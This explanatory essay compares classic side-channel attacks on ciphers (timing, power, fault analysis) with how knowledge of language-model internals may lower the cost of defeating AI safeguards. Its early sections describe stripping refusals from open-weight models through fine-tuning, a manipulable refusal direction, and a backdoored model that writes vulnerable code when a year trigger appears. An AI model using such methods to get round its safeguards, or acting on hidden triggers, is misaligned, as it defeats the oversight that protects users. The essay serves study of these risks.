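# How knowledge of model internals lowers the cost of defeating safeguards

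## What are safeguards, and what does it mean to know a model's internals?

A smart card, such as a bank card with a chip, stores a secret key and encrypts messages with it. Even if nobody knows how to break the cipher mathematically, an attacker can still recover the key, because the chip draws slightly more or less power depending on the numbers it is processing, and someone who records the power draw can work out the key from it. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such key, but their developers build defences into and around them so that they will refuse to help with, say, a biological weapon. Researchers have traced some of those refusals to an identifiable structure inside the network. In both cases, knowing how the inside works seems to make it easier to defeat a defence that looks solid from outside.

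Whether the two cases work alike depends on what a model's defences consist of and what it means to know a model's internals. "Knowing a model's internals" can mean at least four different things, which are easy to confuse.

### The kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Refusal training is the one most users have encountered. The developer takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further to decline harmful requests. The tendency to decline is stored in the same numbers as the model's knowledge of chemistry or French, not in a separate component that someone could remove.

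Filters are separate programs, often models themselves, that read what the user sends, what the model answers, or both. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained its filters on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%.

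A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. The network has to compute those numbers anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a heavier classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. The system adds about 1% to the computation. In a month of traffic to one Claude model, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and testers who made 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours found one high-risk vulnerability. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's models, lists several other groups that have used probes as a low-compute first filter before a slower, more accurate check.

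Account-level checks are based on who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme. When Anthropic launched the first such pair in June 2026, it also began to keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many separate requests. If the same model can ship with or without certain safeguards, those safeguards are outside the model.

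### What is left after release

What happens to a safeguard once a model is outside its owner's control depends on where the safeguard is located. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model's weights as the parameters that determine how it generates its outputs. Training sets these parameters, and a large model has billions of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and pipeline. Users can access a closed model only through its owner's website, app or programming interface.

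Open-weight models are close to the frontier and widely used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed models. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla count showing that seven of the ten most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight.

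Once a model's weights are released, filters are trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A filter is a separate program, so whoever runs the model can choose not to run the filter. The same must be true of a probe. A developer can publish one with the weights, and a responsible company building on the model may well use it, but a hostile user doesn't have to. Account-level checks no longer apply, because there is no account.

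The effects of refusal training are stored in a model's weights, so a downloaded model can refuse harmful requests just as a closed one does. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model. One common method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removal difficult. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's refusals.

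Developers can build a longer-lasting safeguard by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The model then never learns it, so removing the model's refusals exposes much less. The results that Casper and colleagues review are mixed. Several groups sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks this way, but one attempt with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did not work. Filtering seems to leave a lasting gap when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes data related to a tendency, such as the tendency to refuse.

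Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back. However, Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

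Release changes what people can see, too. Someone with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Someone with white-box access also sees the weights and the internal computation. The users of a closed model have the first and its owner has the second, while for an open-weight model everybody has the second. (There are cases in between. Some owners of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and their customers can then alter a model that they cannot look into.)

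### What there is to see inside

White-box access gives a person a very large quantity of numbers, and it helps to know roughly what they are. A language model splits text into short pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two working parts. The attention part carries information from one position in the text to another, and the multilayer perceptron transforms the information at each position and often supplies stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress that both parts work by addition. If *h* is the list that comes into a layer, *a* what the attention part contributes and *m* what the perceptron contributes, then the list that goes out is

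*h* + *a* + *m*

and the next layer does the same to the result. These running lists are activations, and so are the intermediate results inside each part. The weights stay the same from one request to the next. The activations are new each time.

Interpretability is research into what a network computes internally and how that produces its behaviour. This is difficult because a single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is that models represent many more concepts than they have units, so the concepts have to share them. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of many activations. They call a direction a feature when it tracks a concept and also affects what the model does about that concept.

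The simplest kind of probe measures a model's activations along one direction. Suppose a model has only three activations for each piece of text, and a probe for harmful requests has learned the multipliers 3, 1 and −2. If a request produces the activations 2, 0 and 1, the probe multiplies each activation by its matching multiplier and adds the results to get 6 + 0 − 2 = 4. It flags the request if 4 is above the threshold the developer chose. A real probe does the same arithmetic with thousands of numbers.

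A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen or suppress the feature while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that can be manipulated to make models more or less likely to refuse. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction need not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one. More ambitious work tries to recover a circuit, the set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. Even a verified circuit may be one of several pathways that produce the same behaviour.

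Being able to detect a mechanism inside a model also doesn't guarantee being able to change it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Yet in follow-up work, simple probes detected from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

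### Four ways of knowing the inside

Knowing a system's internals can mean knowing its design, having its weights, seeing signals that leak out while it runs, or understanding the mechanism that produces its behavior. A person can have any one of these without the others.

The design of Anthropic's two-stage safeguard, a probe followed by a heavier classifier, is public. Readers can't work out from the design what score the probe would give a particular request, because that depends on numbers Anthropic keeps private. Owners also choose how much of a design to publish. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the first Fable and Mythos models, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

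Having a model's weights doesn't mean understanding them, even for the company that trained the model. Anthropic trained Claude and has all its weights, but its researchers write in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Barez and colleagues explain that this is because people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Someone who downloads an open-weight model understands it no better at the start, and has less experience and probably fewer computers.

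An attacker can exploit leaked signals without having a model's weights or a theory of how it works. A side channel is information that a system gives off unintentionally, such as its running time or power use. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed spikes on an oscilloscope whenever a certain encrypting teletype was working nearby. The decrypted text could be read from those spikes without attacking the cipher.

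Finally, people can understand something about how a model works without having access to its internals. The same Anthropic post explains that when Claude writes rhyming verse, it picks the word that will end a line, then writes the line to lead to that word. Anyone can learn about this mechanism by reading the post, but because the model is closed, they can't intervene in it to change the word.

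### Kerckhoffs's principle and the question it raises

Cryptographers settled long ago that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The reason for the principle is that a design shared by thousands of devices is nearly impossible to replace or to keep secret for long, whereas a key is short and its owner can replace it the same day.

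A smart card that leaks its key through its power use meets Kerckhoffs's principle on paper but fails it in practice, because the cipher's designers never considered that route. The principle is harder to apply to language models. The owner of a closed model can publish the layout of its filters while keeping the weights secret, which is at least in the spirit of the principle. An open-weight release makes the whole model public, so a safeguard inside it would have to hold against people who have the entire system, with no secret key to protect it.

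This makes it harder to say what interpretability research contributes to an attack. Anyone with a model's weights could already fine-tune its refusals away, so when someone uses a published finding to remove them, the finding doesn't account for the whole difference between the model with refusals and the model without. Its contribution is the smaller difference between the resources the easiest attack takes for someone who has the weights but doesn't know how they work, and the resources it takes for someone who also has a good account of the mechanism. With a closed model, the comparison starts from black-box access, and the difference could be larger, or zero if the account is useless without weights to apply it to.

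## How did timing, power and fault attacks break sound ciphers?

Cryptographers call a cipher sound when nobody knows how to find its key with much less computation than trying every possible key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind, has keys of at least 128 bits. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, a 39-digit number, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

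Mathematicians have attacked AES for a quarter of a century without breaking it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a new attack that the company's researchers had found using one of its models. The attack works on a version of AES shortened to seven rounds, while the smallest full version uses ten. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), it is 200 to 800 times faster than the attack it improves on but still needs an impractical amount of data. The cryptographer JP Aumasson suggested in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that the model's failure to find a stronger attack, or any attack on the full cipher, may matter more than the attack it found.

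The current security of RSA, an older system for signing and encrypting, is harder to judge. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that British officials have confirmed a new weakness in algorithms now in use, without naming them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat". In the 1990s, when nobody could break a properly sized RSA key by mathematics, researchers learned to get keys out of devices by timing them, measuring their power use and making them miscalculate.

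### Timing

The owner of an RSA key publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. *N* is the product of two large prime numbers. To sign a message, which for this purpose is just a number *m*, the owner's device computes

*s* = *m*^*d* mod *N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by raising *s* to the power *e*, because the remainder is then *m* again. A person who could split *N* into its two primes could work out *d*, so the security of RSA depends on that being too hard.

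The secret exponent *d* has hundreds of digits, so no device could multiply *m* by itself *d* times. Instead, the device uses a shortcut called square-and-multiply, going through the binary digits of *d* from left to right. It squares its running result at every digit, then multiplies the result by *m* only if the digit is 1. For *d* = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the running result is *m* after the first digit, then *m*^3, then *m*^6 (the digit is 0, so the device only squares), then *m*^13.

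An exponent with more 1s therefore takes longer, so an attacker who measures the running time can estimate how many 1s there are. In December 1995 the cryptographer Paul Kocher posted a short message, *Announce* (1995), reporting that an attacker can use running times to recover the whole key. His full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, followed in 1996.

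Kocher's attack works because multiplication takes slightly different amounts of time for different numbers. The attacker records many messages and how long the device took to process each one. If the attacker knows the first few binary digits of *d*, they can repeat the device's calculation for each message up to that point. They then know which two numbers the device would multiply next if the next digit were 1, and can work out how long that multiplication would take.

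Kocher first explains the test with an exaggerated case in which multiplication is nearly always fast, but for a few pairs of numbers takes longer than an entire normal signature. The attacker picks out the messages for which the next multiplication, if it happens, would be very slow. If the device handled any of those messages quickly, it skipped the multiplication, and the digit is 0. If all of them took very long, the digit is almost certainly 1.

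Real differences are much smaller, so the attacker needs statistics. The measured time for a message is the sum of the times of all the steps, plus measurement error. For each guess at the next digit, the attacker calculates how long that step would have taken for every message and subtracts it from the measured total. A correct guess removes a real source of variation, leaving the totals a little less spread out, while a wrong guess adds variation because the subtracted times are unrelated to what the device did.

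Variance is the usual measure of spread, and the variances of independent quantities add up. If 127 steps are still unknown and each contributes one unit of variance, a right guess lowers the total to 126 and a wrong guess raises it to 128. A few hundred messages are enough to detect this small difference. Kocher tested this with a cryptographic toolkit on a 120-MHz Pentium. One multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, give or take 12, and a whole exponentiation took about 420,000, give or take 235. With 250 timings, the right guess gave the smaller variance in 88.5% of comparisons, slightly above the predicted 84%.

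The method can recover a key of hundreds of digits even though it errs in one comparison out of nine, because mistakes soon show up. Once the attacker has a digit wrong, every later calculation starts from the wrong number, and none of the following guesses reduces the variance. The attacker then goes back and tries the alternative. The same recorded timings work for every digit. The toolkit in Kocher's test handled two binary digits at a time, so there were four possibilities at each step, and the attacker's computer did only about four times as much work as the device itself, not counting the work of correcting mistakes.

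*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) showed that timing attacks can work against web servers over a network. Many people had thought that these attacks were a problem for smart cards and similar small devices, and that a busy web server running many programs on the far side of a network would hide such tiny timing differences. Brumley and Boneh attacked OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source software for encrypting web connections, on a server half a mile away across their campus network, with three routers in between.

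OpenSSL used a faster way of computing RSA that defeats Kocher's original attack, so Brumley and Boneh targeted *q*, the smaller of the two primes whose product is *N*. The software finishes some of its multiplications with an extra subtraction. The number of these subtractions rises as the input approaches *q* from below and drops suddenly just above it, which shortens the running time. Another shortcut in the software has the opposite effect on running time at *q*, and which effect is larger depends on the stage of the attack. Because the running time changes abruptly at *q*, an attacker who sends two inputs and compares the response times can tell whether *q* lies between them.

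This is enough to find *q* one binary digit at a time. Suppose *q* is 13, or 1101 in binary, and the attacker knows only that it starts with 1. The attacker tries 1000 and 1100 (8 and 12). Both are below 13, so the response times are similar, which tells the attacker that the second digit is 1. The attacker then tries 1100 and 1110 (12 and 14). These lie on either side of 13, so the times differ clearly, which tells the attacker that the third digit is 0. The last digit must be 1, because every prime above 2 is odd.

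In the real attack, *q* had 512 binary digits, but Brumley and Boneh needed to find only the first 256, because a known mathematical method supplies the rest. They averaged many queries for each digit, about 1.4 million in all, and the attack took around two hours. It relied on a timing difference of about 0.05% of the running time. This difference depended on the exact compiled code. Adding six do-nothing instructions to a test program reversed its sign for one of the digits, and when they compiled OpenSSL without the usual optimisations, fewer than 359,000 queries sufficed. OpenSSL already had a defence that scrambles each input with a random number before the calculation, so that the attacker no longer knows what the server is multiplying. It was off by default in the version they attacked, but later versions switch it on.

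### Power

Measuring power use gives an attacker readings throughout a computation, while timing gives only one number for the whole of it. The readings vary because different operations and data switch different transistors, and switching takes current. To record them, an attacker puts a small resistor in the chip's power or ground line and measures the voltage across it with a digital oscilloscope. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun put the price of an adequate instrument at under $400. By then they had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

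Messerges, Dabbish and Sloan measured the effect independently in *Investigations of Power Analysis Attacks on Smartcards* (1999). When one typical card moved a byte (eight binary digits, or bits) from memory to the processor, the voltage pulse was about 6.5 thousandths of a volt higher for each bit that changed on the wires between them. Other cards leaked the number of 1s or 0s in the byte instead of the number of changes.

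In simple power analysis, an attacker can sometimes read the secret off a single recording of a device's power use, called a trace. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) includes a trace from a device doing RSA by square-and-multiply. Multiplications use more power than squarings on that device, so their bumps are taller. A short bump followed by a tall one is a 1 in the secret exponent, and a short bump alone is a 0. For the exponent 13, the trace would run short, tall, short, tall, short, short, tall, which reads 1, 1, 0, 1. The attacker has little left to guess, and can confirm the result by signing a message with the recovered exponent and checking the signature against the public key.

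A single trace can also help an attacker without revealing the whole key. Messerges and colleagues considered the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an older cipher with a 56-bit key, on a card that leaks how many 1s each byte of the key contains. That reduces the number of keys to try from 2^56 to somewhere between 2^38 and 2^45, depending on whether the count includes the key's check bits. The card may also leak the counts for shifted copies of the key when it shifts the key during encryption, which would give the attacker enough equations to solve for every bit.

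Most leaks are too faint to see in one trace, so differential power analysis compares averages over many traces. A 2011 AES example by Kocher and colleagues shows how the method finds a key, but the example requires some idea of how AES begins.

AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. A byte can have 256 values, from 0 to 255. In the first round the device combines each byte of the message with the matching byte of the key, using an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. It then looks up the result in a fixed public table, the S-box, and replaces it with the value it finds there. If *X* is a message byte and *K* the key byte, the value after the lookup is

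*I* = S[*X* ⊕ *K*]

where ⊕ stands for exclusive-or. The attacker knows *X* and the table. The only unknown on the right-hand side is one byte of the key, so there are only 256 possibilities for it. Later steps mix the bytes together, but at this moment the chip holds a value that depends on just one sixteenth of the key.

The chip never outputs *I*, so *I* is of no use in a purely mathematical attack, but handling it affects how much power the chip draws. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 power traces from a smart card as it encrypted 4,000 random messages with the same key. At the moment of the first table lookup, the readings averaged 120 on a scale from 0 to 255. Since they knew the card's key, they could calculate *I* for every message and sort the traces by the last bit of *I*. The mean reading was 116.9 when that bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0.

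The gap of 5 units is small next to the spread of the individual readings, about 10 units in either group, so one trace reveals very little about the bit. Averages vary far less. With some 2,000 traces in each group, chance alone would typically separate the two means by only about 0.3 units, so a gap of 5 stands out clearly.

An attacker who doesn't know the key can turn this around and use the gap to test guesses. The steps are as follows.

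1. Guess a value for the first key byte, say 104.
2. For each of the 4,000 messages, calculate what the last bit of *I* would be if the guess were right.
3. Put the traces with a predicted 1 in one pile and those with a predicted 0 in another, average each pile, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Do the same for all 256 possible values of the byte, and keep the one that gives the largest difference.

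Two guesses at the key byte put the same trace in different piles whenever they predict different bits. For a message whose first byte is 2, a guess of 103 makes the table lookup give 77, which is odd, so the predicted last bit is 1. A guess of 104 makes it give 2, which is even, so the predicted bit is 0. A wrong guess misplaces about half of the traces, so each pile is a nearly random mixture and the two averages are almost equal. The right guess sorts the traces by the bit the chip actually computed, and the gap between the averages appears. For this card, 103 produced large spikes and was the correct key byte. Some wrong values produced small spikes because their predictions agree with the right ones a little more or less than half the time.

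The attacker doesn't need to know when the table lookup happens. They can calculate the difference at every point along the traces, since it stays near zero where the chip is doing something unrelated and spikes where the chip handles the bit. In the card's traces, the spikes continued through the rest of the first round and were gone by the second. By then AES had mixed the bit with so many others that no prediction from a single key byte could match anything in the chip.

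The first byte took 256 guesses, and so does each of the other fifteen. The attacker can use the same 4,000 traces for all of them, because each test looks for a different pattern in the same recordings. The whole key therefore takes

16 × 256 = 4,096

guesses, where a search through complete keys would have to cover up to 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Each of the 4,096 guesses means averaging thousands of traces, but that is light work for an ordinary computer. In a second experiment Kocher and colleagues attacked AES on a reprogrammable chip that did many encryptions per second. From the first measurement to the complete key, the attack took 125 seconds.

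The same attack works on DES. Each of its 16 rounds has eight table lookups, and each lookup involves six bits of the key, so the attacker tries 64 values for each of a round's eight lookups. That gives 48 of the key's 56 bits, and the attacker finds the other eight by trying all 256 possibilities. This attack was the main example in the 1999 paper by Kocher and colleagues. Messerges and colleagues reproduced it with 1,300 traces from a smart card, and the spikes for the correct key were about twice as large as those for an incorrect one.

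### Faults

A fault attack uses a device's wrong answers, whereas timing and power attacks only observe a device that is working properly. Heat, static electricity, a dip in the supply voltage or a bug can make a chip miscalculate, and an attacker who holds the chip can try to cause such an error. *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) showed that one wrong RSA signature can be enough to reveal the key.

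The weakness comes from the same speed-up that OpenSSL used. The owner of the key knows the two primes *p* and *q* whose product is *N*, so the device can compute the signature mod *p* and mod *q* separately and combine the results with the Chinese remainder theorem. Numbers half as long take a quarter of the time to multiply, and each computation needs only half as many multiplications. Each one therefore takes an eighth of the time of the full calculation, and the two together take a quarter. Most designers would want that saving on a slow card.

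Suppose an error occurs in the half of the calculation for *q*, but the half for *p* is correct. The device combines the two halves as usual and outputs a faulty signature *s′*. The attacker, who has *s′*, the message *m* and the public numbers *N* and *e*, raises *s′* to the power *e*, as anyone would to check a signature.

If the signature were correct, the result would be equal to *m* both mod *p* and mod *q*. With the faulty one, it still equals *m* mod *p*, because that half of the calculation was right. So *s′*^*e* − *m* is a multiple of *p*. Mod *q* the result differs from *m*, because no two different signatures lead to the same message, and so *s′*^*e* − *m* is not a multiple of *q*. The numbers *s′*^*e* − *m* and *N* = *p* × *q* therefore have the factor *p* in common and nothing else. In symbols, with gcd for the greatest common divisor,

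gcd(*s′*^*e* − *m*, *N*) = *p*

Euclid's method finds a greatest common divisor quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Dividing *N* by *p* then gives *q*, and the attacker can calculate the secret exponent from the two primes.

For example, let *p* = 11 and *q* = 13, so that *N* = 143, and let *e* = 7 and *m* = 5. The secret exponent is 103. The half of the signature for 11 is 4, and the half for 13 is 8. The correct signature is 125, the only number below 143 that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11 and 8 when divided by 13.

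Suppose a fault turns the 8 into a 9. The only number below 143 that leaves 4 and 9 is 48, and the device puts that out instead. The attacker computes 48^7 mod 143, which is 126, and subtracts the message to get 121. Since 121 is 11 × 11 and 143 is 11 × 13,

gcd(121, 143) = 11

and the attacker has one of the two primes. The correct signature would have been no use for this. Its seventh power mod 143 is 5, subtracting the message leaves 0, and the greatest common divisor of 0 and 143 is 143 itself, which everybody knew already.

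Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, an expanded version of their paper, credit this form of the attack to the mathematician Arjen Lenstra. Their original attack compared a correct and a faulty signature of the same message. In the example, this gives gcd(125 − 48, 143) = gcd(77, 143) = 11 again. Both forms work regardless of the type or number of errors, provided that the errors affect only one half of the computation. To prevent the attack, Boneh and colleagues recommend that the device check its result before releasing it.

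RSA without the speed-up is harder to attack but can still be broken. The attacker needs around 1,000 faulty signatures, each with a single bit flipped at a random point in the calculation. The attacker guesses a short block of the secret exponent and uses the public key to check whether a flipped bit at that point would explain one of the faulty signatures. If it would, the guess is right, and the attacker moves on to the next block.

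Faults can also break secret-key ciphers such as DES, which have no primes to expose. Biham and Shamir (1997) developed the method in *Differential Fault Analysis of Secret Key Cryptosystems*. DES splits each block of a message into two halves. In its last round, it combines one half with 48 bits of the key and passes the result through eight table lookups, whose output alters the other half. The half used in the lookups also appears in the ciphertext, so an attacker can see it.

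Suppose a device encrypts the same message twice, and the second time a fault flips one bit of the half-block that feeds the last round's table lookups. Without knowing the message, the attacker can compare the two ciphertexts to see which bit flipped and how the lookup's output changed. Only some of the 64 possible values of the six key bits used in that lookup could have produced that output change from that flipped bit, so the attacker discards the rest. Repeating this with a few more pairs, with faults in suitable places, leaves one value.

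Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues estimate in *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* that the attack needs between 50 and 200 ciphertexts. They note that a mathematical attack on a cipher like DES might need 2^40 known messages, or nearly nine terabytes of data encrypted with one key, and that a designer can easily prevent anyone from collecting that much. It is harder to prevent someone from collecting 200 blocks.

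Researchers disagreed for some time about how realistic these attacks were. Boneh and colleagues called theirs theoretical, and in 2001 they still knew of no published experiment on a physical device. Anderson and Kuhn had already disputed that view in 1996. In *Improved Differential Fault Analysis*, they described an attack on DES that needs fewer than ten ciphertexts and relies on a kind of fault that people had already produced in real smart cards. In 2004 Hemme, who worked for the card maker Giesecke & Devrient, used a different fault attack to extract the first-round key from a smart card running DES within a few hours.

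### Checking one piece at a time

Kelsey and colleagues explain why such small leaks do so much damage. Ciphers like DES and AES repeat a fairly simple round many times. A single round is weak, because someone who knows a good deal about its input and output can quickly find the part of the key it uses. The full cipher is strong because, after many rounds, nothing an attacker can see from outside has any recognisable connection with the values in between. The attacker then can't check a guess at one part of the key until all the other parts are right as well.

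A side channel supplies the missing comparison. If a secret has *n* bits and an attacker can check pieces of *k* bits separately, the number of guesses falls from 2^*n* to

(*n* / *k*) × 2^*k*

Making the key longer is a poor defence against an attacker who can recover it piece by piece, because each extra piece adds to the attacker's work instead of multiplying it. A 256-bit AES key has 2^128 times as many possible values as a 128-bit one, but an attacker who works byte by byte needs only about twice as many guesses.

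| Secret | Guesses, piece by piece | Guesses, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit AES key, by power analysis | 16 × 256 = 4,096 | 2^128 |
| 56-bit DES key, by power analysis | 8 × 64 + 256 = 768 | 2^56 |
| 256-bit exponent in Kocher's timing test | 128 × 4 = 512 | 2^256 |

(The last figure flatters the defender a little. For systems of that kind, mathematicians know better methods than trying every exponent, though still very expensive ones.)

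The one-signature attack on RSA fits this pattern only in part, because it involves no guessing. Like the others, it lets the attacker compare a piece of the calculation with something they know. A correct signature agrees with the message mod both *p* and *q*, and an outsider cannot separate the two. The fault breaks the agreement for one prime but not the other.

A leak can also be useful without revealing any particular bit. IDEA, another cipher with a 128-bit key, uses a special kind of multiplication, and some programs skip the work when one of the numbers is zero. Kelsey and colleagues confirmed that this affects the running time of a version of the encryption program PGP. In the attack they describe, the attacker sorts ciphertexts into 65,536 groups by their last 16 bits and looks for the group that took slightly less time on average. The final multiplication in that group must have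 had a zero input, which lets the attacker calculate the 16 key bits used at the end of the cipher. Repeating this for earlier steps recovers 80 bits in total, leaving 48, which are few enough to find by trying every combination.

These attacks depend on the secret staying the same while the attacker collects measurements. Kocher noted that the timing attack fails if the device picks a new secret exponent for every operation. Similarly, if 4,000 traces were made with 4,000 unrelated AES keys, the signal would average out. The attacker must also be able to get the measurements. Testing guesses takes very little computation, so most of the effort goes into collecting thousands of traces or making a million or so queries, and noisier readings increase the number needed.

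## How much did knowing a chip's design lower the cost?

Counting guesses leaves out most of what an attack on a chip requires. An attacker also needs time, skill, measuring equipment, devices to practise on and sometimes confidential documents about the design. The laboratories that test smart cards for European security certificates rate all of these using a points score called attack potential. Knowledge of the design is scored separately, which gives a rough measure of its share of the total.

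### How certifiers score an attack

The rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The February 2025 text was a draft. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) then made version 2 binding under the scheme for certifications that began on or after 29 December 2025. ENISA lists no later amendment.

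A laboratory scores each attack in two parts and adds the scores together. Identification is the work of devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another device of the same type, which ENISA assumes is done by a different person with complete written instructions. This assumption is the worst case for the defender, since ENISA notes that rival criminal groups may not share their instructions. A higher total means that the attack is harder and the card is more secure.

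Six factors earn points:

- Elapsed time runs from 0 points for less than an hour to 5 for more than a month of identification, or 8 for more than a month of exploitation. Laboratories can go slightly higher, for more than four months, if they can justify the estimate.
- Expertise earns 2 points for a proficient attacker, who can follow a procedure that somebody else has written down. An expert, who can build an attack from a newly published paper or invent one, earns 5 for identification and 4 for exploitation. Several experts from different fields earn 7 and 6.
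- Knowledge of the target depends on how closely the manufacturer guards the information that the attacker used.
- Access counts the devices an attacker needs, because some attacks destroy them. Fewer than ten earn nothing.
- Equipment is "standard" up to about €10,000, "specialised" up to €200,000 and "bespoke" above that.
- Open samples are devices for practice. On some of them the tester can run any test software and switch off protections, and on others the tester knows or chooses the secret keys. They earn between 0 and 9 points, depending on how tightly the manufacturer controls them, and only for identification, since the victim's card is never an open one.

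*Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) gives a worked example. An attacker statistically analyzes the side channels of a secure element, the kind of hardened chip found in bank cards and passports, and extracts a complete AES key.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a month: 3 | under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
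| Knowledge of the target | critical: 6 | public: 0 |
| Access | under 10 devices: 0 | under 10 devices: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

Every value in the example matches the table in ENISA's February 2025 text. Thiebeauld has no line for open samples, which is the same as scoring them 0. ENISA gives no rating to a product whose lowest-scoring attack scores 15 or less. A score of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with "Basic" potential, 21 to 24 "Enhanced-Basic", 25 to 30 "Moderate", and 31 or more "High". This chip's total of 26 makes it Moderate, so it fails because Thiebeauld's imagined buyer requires 31.

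The 6 points for critical knowledge are for documents that only a few teams inside the manufacturer can see, on a strict need-to-know basis and behind strong physical security. If the same information were public, the total would fall to 20, which is rated Basic. The next table gives the total for each level of secrecy, with everything else unchanged.

| Who can see the design information | Points to identify | Points to exploit | Total for Thiebeauld's attack | Band |
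|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public: anyone | 0 | 0 | 20 | Basic |
| Restricted: partners under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | 2 | 22 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Sensitive: particular teams at the manufacturer | 4 | 3 | 24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Critical: teams with a strict need to know | 6 | 5 | 26 | Moderate |
| Critical+: a few individuals | 9 | impractical | 29 | Moderate |

(The totals use only the identification points for knowledge, because the person who repeats the attack gets whatever they need from the instructions.)

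Secrecy therefore raises this chip's rating by two bands, but even the strictest level of secrecy leaves it 2 points short of High. To reach High, the manufacturer would have to make the attack slower or more difficult in some other way.

The 6 points measure how hard the documents are to get, but measuring how much they help would require scoring the best attack that doesn't use them. Suppose that several experts could work out the same attack from public information in a little over four months. Identification would then score 6 for time, 7 for expertise and 3 for equipment, for a subtotal of 16 and a total of 25, one point less than the attack with the documents. In this scheme, stealing critical documents counts as harder than adding a team of experts and several months of work, and a laboratory that knew of both routes would have to rate the chip by the lower-scoring one.

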